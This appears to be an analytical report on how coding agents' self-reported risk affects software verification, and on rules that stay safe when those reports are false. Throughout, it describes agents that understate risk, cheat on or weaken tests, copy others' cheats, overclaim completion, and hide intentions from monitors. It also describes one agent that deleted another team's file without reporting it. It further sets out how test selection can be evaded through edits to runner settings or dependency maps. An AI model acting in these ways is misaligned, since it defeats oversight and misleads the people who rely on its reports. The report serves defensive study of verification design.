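k(r − p)² + k·p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the report, so the agent does best by reporting its risk estimate honestly if the project observes Y and the agent cares only about its score. Neither condition is likely to hold when the estimate determines how thoroughly the change is checked.

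Light checks miss many faults, so the project often doesn't learn whether a change was faulty. Suppose light checks find half of all faults and deep checks find 90%. The project runs deep checks on changes rated at 1% or more, and scores each estimate by what the checks find. If a change has a true risk of 1.6% and the agent reports 0.8%, light checks will find a fault in 0.8% of such changes, so the report looks perfectly calibrated. If the agent reports 1.6%, deep checks will find a fault in 1.44% of them. The honest report has almost twice the expected loss, which gives the agent an incentive to understate the risk.

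To fix this, the project can score estimates only on changes it has fully checked, and weight each score by the inverse of the change's chance of being fully checked. If it fully checks 5% of low-rated changes, each one checked counts 20 times. Without the weighting, if all high-rated changes got full checks, an agent could avoid 95% of its scoring losses by rating everything low risk.

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being chosen, and its score is divided by that chance, students can expect the same grade on average as if the assistant had marked everything, so they have no reason to neglect the questions that are less likely to be graded. However, individual scores vary a lot, especially when checks are rare.

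They also prove that some randomness is necessary in the decision markets they study, where several experts make forecasts in turn. Othman and Sandholm had shown in 2010 that a single forecaster can't be kept honest if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, because the forecast affects which outcome is observed. For example, an expert who has found an error in the forecast for solar power might give a falsely low forecast for wind power, so that the company invests in solar and the expert gets credit for the correction.

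A software change is faulty or sound before anyone checks it, so an audit after a light check can still reveal which it is. This makes the problem easier for software projects than for a company that invests in solar power and never learns what wind power would have earned.

### When the agent cares about the decision

The Brier rule also assumes that the forecaster has no stake in how the forecast is used. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops this assumption. In one example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above a certain level. If the forecaster has a connection to the hall's owner, an ordinary scoring rule may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain.

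Boutilier proves that the payment keeps the forecaster honest only if it equals a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. In the model above, the project would deduct 1 when a lightly checked change was sound and 5 when it was faulty. It would need audits to know which deduction applied, and would also need to know how much the agent valued acceptance and saved effort.

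Without the deduction, the agent weighs the gain G against the cost of understating the risk. To get light checks, it only has to report a number just below the threshold. If the true risk is a distance x above the threshold, this costs about k·x², so misreporting pays when x is less than

√(G/k)

If the threshold is 1% and the other numbers are as before, an agent with k = 100 gains by understating any risk between 1% and about 13%. Raising k to 10,000 shrinks that range to between 1% and about 2%, but the agent would then lose about 9,800 for a single faulty change it had rated just below 1%, compared with a reward of 10 for acceptance.

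The remaining misreports do limited harm because they occur close to the threshold, where light and deep checks have nearly the same expected cost to the project. Skipping the deep checks on a change with a 2% risk loses the project $20 on average, compared with $240 at 13%. Boutilier also considers keeping the threshold secret, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. An agent that submits thousands of changes might work out roughly where the threshold is.

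Another option is to ask the agent which checks to run instead of asking for a probability. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a decision-maker can give a single expert an incentive to recommend the action the decision-maker would prefer, without making random decisions. For example, an agent that bore a fixed share of both the checking costs and the losses from escaped faults, and had no other stake, would choose deep checks whenever they were worthwhile for the project. But the project would have to trace each escaped fault back to the change that caused it, which could take months.

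A project could also have several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is another's loss. According to *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), Hudson showed in 2025 that this can avoid the problem Othman and Sandholm found. The coding agent would still gain from having its change accepted, so the forecasters should be other models that gain nothing from acceptance.

### Why the agent doesn't have to intend anything

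The model describes an agent that weighs its options, but training can produce the same behavior without any calculation or wish to deceive. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different behaviors, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely.

Suppose 30% of an agent's changes are faulty, and the agent sometimes describes its changes as routine and sometimes warns that they might break something. With the numbers above, the project accepts 85% of the changes described as routine and 73% of those with a warning. The changes described as routine also avoid the deep checks, which reduce the reward. The average reward is 2.2 higher for the routine description, although the code is equally good, so training would favor that description.

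A team can create the same pressure without training a model. If it compares two versions of an agent by how many of their changes get merged and how quickly, it may keep the version that gives lower risk estimates. Those estimates would look just like honest overconfidence, and the agent's reasoning might contain no sign of a lie.

This also limits what audits can do. A penalty for a failed audit works only if it affects something that shapes the agent's behavior, such as its training, its instructions or the choice of which version to use. Recording the failure has no deterrent effect if nobody uses the record for any of these.

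### How agents behave when acceptance is at stake

None of the following studies let an agent's risk estimate determine how much its work was checked, so their evidence is only indirect. They show how often agents prioritize passing a check over doing the task properly, and when agents fail to look for problems.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A project that relied on such an agent's own account would not have known that anything was wrong.

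The large gap in cheating rates between models suggests that the incentive problem may be mild for some agents and severe for others. But an agent that rarely cheats might still understate its risk estimates, since lowering one from 3% to 0.9% is much less blatant than deleting a file and breaks no explicit rule.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code that their instructions forbade. They could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. Among agents working alone who read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams who didn't read this and had no earlier work to copy, 4 of 68 cheated. Knowing how acceptance worked seems to have changed the agents' behavior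 without further training.

Cheating also spread between agents. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in a shared record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record also said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. These results suggest that catching a cheat is not enough to stop others from copying it, but they don't test the deterrent in the model, because the audits and reviews carried no penalty for the agent that read about them.

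Agents might copy low risk estimates in the same way if they can read past pull requests and see which ones passed quickly. A project could reduce this danger by keeping estimates out of the records that agents read. Some models may need less protection. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Threatening a penalty can reduce cheating, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under the strict instructions, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure. The study tested only a written warning, so a penalty applied in training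 might work better or worse.

Agents can also check too little without cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance two goals, catching nearly every case and keeping costs down, and could not fully meet both.

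With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to notice that it was harming patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and the basic teams. They explained much less of the gap on another task, building a news recommender.

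A member of such a team might honestly report a low risk because its own module works, while nobody has tested how the modules work together. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a shared safety document. A project that asks teams for risk estimates could similarly make one agent responsible for estimating the risk of the whole change. The study covered only Claude models and measured the safety of the finished programs, not the accuracy of risk reports.

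### Rewarding honest reports separately

Supporters of letting the agent decide can reply that the problem comes from tying the report to the reward for acceptance. If training rewards honesty separately, the agent need not lose reward by admitting a fault.

There is some evidence that rewarding a model's self-report separately from its work can make the report more honest. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession", an account of whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. When the model had lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

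Separately rewarding an agent for admitting faults gives it a reason to reveal them, and also avoids a danger of relying on penalties. Vaid cites earlier research in which Baker and colleagues made a monitor's assessment of a model's reasoning part of the model's training reward. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. Penalties for faults found in audits could likewise teach an agent to write faults that audits tend to miss.

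But when a confession triggers deep checks, it is no longer separate from the reward for acceptance. Suppose the agent admits that it guessed at a requirement. The project then checks its work more thoroughly, finds the fault and rejects the change, so the agent loses the reward because it confessed.

A developer can preserve the separation during training by running the same full checks on every change, whatever the agent reports. The report then can't affect the reward for the work, so G is zero, and a proper score for the estimate gives the agent a reason to be honest. After training, the project can use the agent's estimates to set verification depth, as long as nobody uses the acceptance results that follow to train the agent or pick its next version. This restriction may be hard to maintain, because records of which changes were accepted are an obvious source of training data. The agent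 might also learn to recognize when its estimate affects the checks, and report differently then.

Even a perfectly honest confession can reveal a guess or a skipped test, but not a misreading that the agent never noticed.

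## Selection rules that hold whatever the agent reports

Audits, scoring rules and separate rewards may make an agent's reports more honest, but a project often can't tell how well they work. The project can instead choose a rule that protects it even when a report is wrong.

Call a selection rule sound if its limit on missed failures holds for every report the agent could make. The report includes the agent's risk estimate, its description of the change, any statement that tests passed, and any request for more or fewer checks. Let F(x) be the set of existing tests that would fail on a change x, and let S(x, r) be the set of tests the rule selects if the agent reports r. A rule that allows no missed failures is sound if

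F(x) ⊆ S(x, r) for every x and every r

So the selected tests always include every failing test. A rule that allows a small share of misses is also sound if that share stays within the limit for every r.

A threshold on the agent's own risk estimate is not sound. Suppose the project skips some tests whenever the estimate is below 1%. If the agent reports 0.5% for every change, those tests will never run, even on changes that would make them fail. With an accurate and honest agent, such a threshold might still be more efficient on average than a sound rule, which has to allow for the worst possible report.

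### Running everything

If a project runs every test on every change, the agent's report can't affect which tests run, so it can't cause a missed failure. The project only has to keep its tests intact and make sure they fail reliably when something is wrong. The drawback is that running everything is expensive and slow. In the Mozilla simulation, the wait for a first result was about seven months.

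The guarantee covers only the tests that exist. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 repair attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B in which a test the agent chose had passed. In 52% of them, the agent had run the test file or module that the benchmark's hidden tests belong to, yet 28% of those patches failed the hidden tests. The other rules below have the same limit because they also choose among existing tests.

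The project also has to take the result from the test run itself, not from the agent's summary. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, found that agents can report the facts of a check correctly and still give the wrong verdict. The reverse also happened in one experiment, where all 122 verdicts the agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond what the check covered.

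In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' claims of completion with official test results on 87 tasks. The models claimed success 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they achieved it. The researchers then built SpecHarness, in which the agent can only propose that its work is complete, and an outside program decides whether the evidence supports this. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks wrongly accepted as complete fell from 28.7% to 6.9%. When they removed the part that records results on the outside program's authority, the share rose to 25.3%. The runs differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that part.

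### Safe selection computed outside the agent's reach

The guarantee of safe selection holds only if nothing but the code has changed. According to *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022), experiments on regression testing commonly make this assumption. Researchers can hold the environment fixed, but a coding agent that can edit a whole repository may change the environment too. For the guarantee to hold whatever the agent reports, a tool outside the agent's control has to compute the selection from inputs the agent can't alter.

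The savings can be small. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on 500 Python commits, the file-level tool EkstaP missed no affected tests but cut testing time by only 3.1% on average. On five of the ten projects, it took longer than running every test. NameRTS cut testing time by 45.6% but missed affected tests in two commits. A Python project that needs a strict guarantee may therefore do about as well running every test.

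### Protecting the rule's inputs

A selection tool depends on the tests, the records of what each test uses, the build settings and the environment. An agent can alter any of these without meaning to deceive anyone, for example while tidying a configuration file. The right response depends on what the change touches:

| What the change touches | What could go wrong | What the project should do |
|---|---|---|
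| Library versions, compiler options, data files | The tool may not know which tests they affect | Run everything |
| Existing tests | A weakened test may pass on faulty code | Run the old versions too, and send any that fail to a person |
| Test-runner settings, CI scripts | Even a full run may skip tests or hide failures | Run everything under the last accepted settings, and have a person approve the edit |
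| Dependency records, lists of files to ignore | Later changes may not trigger the tests they need | Have a person approve the edit |

A full test run is enough for a library upgrade because the tests are still sound. If a change weakens the tests, they could all pass on faulty code, so a full run is not enough.

Datadog's *Test Impact Analysis*, the guide to a commercial selection tool, lists four kinds of change the tool can't detect by default: changes to library dependencies, compiler options, external services and data files that tests read. A project can mark files as "tracked", so that any change to them triggers every test. An external service can change without any edit to the repository, so tests that depend on one should run every time.

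Since a list of tracked files may be incomplete, it is safer to run the whole test suite whenever a change includes a file type the tool can't analyze. Microsoft (2017) described a tool that could analyze C# and Visual Basic files and ran the whole suite if a change included any other type.

However, Microsoft's current guide, *Speed up testing by using Test Impact Analysis (TIA)*, also explains how to make the tool ignore chosen file types. Its example is .csproj files, which hold a project's build settings. An agent that could edit this filter could change the build settings without triggering the full suite.

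Microsoft's tool also accepts a handwritten map of which tests depend on which files, and the guide recommends keeping it in the repository. If an agent deletes a link from the map, nothing may go wrong at first, but later changes to that file will no longer trigger the test. CircleCI, a CI provider, describes a safer arrangement. Its tool normally builds the dependency records on the project's main branch and uses them to select tests for other branches, so an author's unmerged edits don't affect the records.

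Edits to tests are harder to handle because agents make them so often. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps (88%), which is expected because the tasks asked for new tests. If a project required a person to review every test edit, that person would have to look at most changes.

*Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) describes a method that can narrow this down. Anand wanted to find which existing tests a commit had broken in open-source Python libraries. None of the 1,005 tests that the commits had not edited failed, because CI normally blocks a commit that leaves an existing test failing. When developers change behavior on purpose, they update the affected tests in the same commit. Anand therefore ran the old versions of the edited test files against the new code, and 184 of 10,369 tests (1.8%) failed.

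A project can also run the old tests on an agent's new code. A failure means either a regression or an intended change in behavior, and a person can decide which. This would catch an agent that deleted a test or loosened what it requires. The number of failures to review should be manageable, since Anand deliberately picked commits that had removed many test conditions, and ordinary commits would produce fewer failures.

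The test environment also needs protection. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) points out that an agent can write test-runner settings in its own working directory, and that one such setting could make the runner skip a folder of tests. The project should therefore run the acceptance tests on a clean copy that the agent can't write to, using runner settings from the last accepted version. It should also confirm that the version it merges is identical to the one it tested.

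### A floor the agent can raise but not lower

A project can use the agent's knowledge without losing the guarantee by letting the agent add checks but never remove them. Let S be the safe set of tests that the tool computes, and let R be the tests the agent requests. The project runs S ∪ R, which contains every test in either set. The proof takes two lines:

1. Because S is safe, F(x) ⊆ S.
2. Because S ⊆ S ∪ R for every R, F(x) ⊆ S ∪ R for every R.

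Any set of tests that contains a safe set is therefore safe too. If the project runs a safe set plus any tests the agent requests, it runs every test that would fail, even if the agent requests no tests or useless ones. For checks that come in levels, such as the number of reviewers, the project can use its own minimum or the agent's request, whichever is higher.

Existing tools allow requests of this kind. With Datadog's tool, whoever writes a risky commit can add "ITR:NoSkip" to the commit message to make every test run. Meta's RADAR lets human authors ask for a reviewer.

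The project has to make sure that a request can't remove any tests. An agent that could write its request as a free-form command might include an option that excludes tests. If the run has a time limit, the safe set should go first so that requested tests don't use up the time it needs. The project should also run requested tests separately, because one test can leave behind data that changes the result of another.

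This rule still lets an agent act on what only it knows. In the earlier timeout example, both changes get the same minimum checks, but the agent that guessed can ask for a reviewer or for tests of code it didn't examine.

Suppose the minimum includes the tests but no reviewer, and the extra check in the earlier example of 1,000 changes is a review. If the agent requests reviews for 48 of the 100 risky changes, the net gain is $10,200. If it requests none, there is no gain, but the project still has all the protection of the minimum.

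The project should set the minimum level of verification as if the agent will never request more. If the project leaves reviews out of that minimum because it expects the agent to ask for them, the guarantee on test failures still holds, but the project relies on the agent's report for every problem that only a reviewer can catch.

### Learned selection with random audits

A project measures a learned model's accuracy on past authors' changes. A new agent's faults may follow a different pattern, even if all its reports are honest. For example, the agent might run the tests closest to its edit and fix any failures before submitting. The remaining failures would then be in more distant tests, which the model may rank low because past authors rarely broke them.

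A false report can also reduce testing directly if the model reads text that the author wrote, such as the test plan used in Meta's risk score. The project should therefore base the selection only on facts it can establish itself, and use random audits to measure how many faulty changes the model misses. Facebook did full runs on a random sample of changes for this purpose.

The rule of three shows how many audits this takes. A change counts as faulty if at least one existing test would fail on it, and as missed if the model selects none of those tests. If the model misses a share q of faulty changes, the chance of seeing no misses among n of them is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn). This falls to 5% when qn is about 3. If n audited faulty changes include no misses, the project can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n.

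The table shows what this means if 2% of changes are faulty and the project audits 100 changes a week.

| Limit on the miss rate | Faulty changes needed, with no misses | Changes to audit | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3,000 | 30 weeks |
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 | Almost 3 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150,000 | Almost 29 years |

If the agents submit 1,000 changes a week, the project would need almost three years to establish the 0.1% limit, even if it audited every change, and the model would save nothing during that time. One miss among the 3,000 faulty changes would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The project would also have to restart the count whenever it switched to a new agent, so it may never reach the strictest limit.

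Counting all changes instead of only the faulty ones can make this evidence look stronger than it is. If 3,000 audited changes include no misses, the project can be 95% confident that the model misses a failure in fewer than 0.1% of all changes. But if only 2% of changes are faulty, the model could still be missing almost 5% of the faulty ones.

The limit also holds only while the agent behaves as it did during the audits. If the agent's report affects the selection and the agent later reports lower risks, the project could miss far more failures than the audits suggested. Keeping the report out of the selection, or allowing it only to add tests, avoids this problem.

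A project can also use a learned model without accepting any extra misses, by using it only to order the tests. The project still runs the whole safe set before accepting a change, but starts with the tests the model predicts are most likely to fail. Many faulty changes would then fail sooner, while sound changes would take as long to test as before.

### Light checks now and a full run later

Maintainers can accept changes after light checks and run the full test suite later on the combined result. Suppose a full run starts every I hours and takes R hours. A fault merged just after one run starts isn't tested until the next, up to I hours later, and that run takes another R hours. If an existing test can detect the fault, maintainers learn of it within I + R hours, whatever the agent reported.

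If a full test run takes one hour and starts every four hours, a fault it can catch goes unnoticed for at most five hours. At 50 changes an hour, about 200 changes land between the start of one full run and the next. The project can find the faulty one by repeatedly halving the range and rerunning the failing test, which takes about eight steps.

This rule limits how long a fault survives, but it doesn't prevent the fault from being merged or limit the damage it does in the meantime. Other agents may build on the faulty code within those five hours. If the project releases that code, the fault could do harm that a later test run can't undo, such as deleting customer records. The project should therefore release only versions that have passed a full run. Datadog's tool turns test selection off on the main branch by default, so that all tests run before the code reaches production.

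The agent must not be able to postpone or cancel the full run. Regular full runs also help check the selection itself. Microsoft suggests running the selected tests first, then the whole suite, and comparing the failures. The selection may have missed any failure that appears only in the full run.

### When a passed check stops counting

An agent may run a test, see it pass and then edit the code again, so the result may no longer apply. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted an agent's claim that it had verified its work as unsupported unless a relevant check had run after the last edit to the source code. The study covered 510 runs under each of two setups, and 22 runs (4%) in one and 32 (6%) in the other ended with an unsupported claim.

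Protecting records from tampering doesn't solve this problem. In Ghosh's PCM protocol, an agent's claims come with records that the agent can't write or alter. Ghosh tested the protocol on 712 false claims, and it accepted only 10. In all 10, the tests had passed at first but failed after the code changed.

The simplest rule is that a pass counts only for the exact version of the code, tests, settings and environment that produced it. SpecHarness applies this rule by treating a result as out of date if any of these versions has changed, and as unknown if version information is missing. Li and colleagues made 248 changes that should have voided earlier results. SpecHarness voided the results in every case, and rechecking restored 95.8%. Without the version rule, the old results remained usable in every case.

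*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a similar rule to a coding agent that was rebuilding 25 programs. A separate program kept a receipt for each check and could block the agent's next step. It did so 40 times, 26 because the code had changed since the last check and 14 because a failed or unavailable check would otherwise have counted as a success. Of the 933 receipts, 515 were inconclusive, so a project also needs a rule for inconclusive checks, and the safe choice is not to count them as passes.

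Voiding every result after every edit can be wasteful. If an agent edits one comment after running 10,000 tests, all 10,000 would have to run again. Safe selection can rerun fewer tests by keeping a test's earlier pass if nothing the test depends on has changed since. The test must have passed before. In an example from Datadog's *How It Works*, a commit doesn't affect a test, but the tool runs it anyway because the test has no earlier pass on record.

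A project might save more by asking a model which earlier passes still hold. Anand compared this with testmon, a Python tool that records which lines each test runs. The sample contained 604 tests, 151 of which a later commit had broken:

| Method | Tests to rerun | Broken tests still counted as passing |
|---|---|---|
| testmon | 52% | 13% |
| Model reading the test and the edit (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 22% | 28% |

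The model needed far fewer reruns but missed more than a quarter of the broken tests, so its judgement can't replace a safe rule. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, caught all 22 broken tests in a separate sample, but by the rule of three its miss rate could be as high as about 13%.

Testmon missed only broken tests for which it had no record. A project could therefore also rerun every test without a record. In this sample, that would have caught all 151 broken tests and raised the share of tests rerun from 52% to about 72%.

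A passing test result can also go out of date because someone else's change lands first. Suppose one agent renames a function and updates everything that calls it, while another adds a new call under the old name. Both changes pass their tests separately, but the combined program breaks. In one of Du and colleagues' experiments, a team of agents adopted a rule for such cases. Test results had to be labeled with the exact version under review, and the tests had to run again if the shared code had changed since the last run.

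Safe selection can reduce this work too. A test can keep its passing result from the shared code if the new change doesn't affect it, or its passing result from the new change if the other changes that have landed since don't affect it. Only tests affected by both the new change and the other changes have to run again. If the new change affects 200 tests, the other changes affect 300, and 15 tests are in both groups, the project reruns only those 15.

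### How the rules compare

The table includes the agent's own estimate used alone. All the guarantees cover only failures that existing tests can detect.

| Rule | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can a false report break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | Runs every test that would fail | Tests and settings are intact | No |
| Safe selection outside the agent's reach | Runs every test that would fail | As above, and the tool is correct, its records are up to date and only code it can analyze has changed | No |
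| Safe minimum plus the agent's requests | Runs every test that would fail | As for safe selection, and requests can only add checks | No |
| Learned selection with random audits | With 95% confidence, misses fewer than about 3/n of faulty changes, after n with no misses | Audits are random, and the agent and its work stay similar | Yes, if the report can reduce the selection; otherwise no |
| Light checks now, full run later | Reveals a fault within I + R hours, but doesn't stop it from landing | The agent can't delay the full run | No |
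| The agent's own estimate alone | None | The estimate is accurate and honest | Yes |
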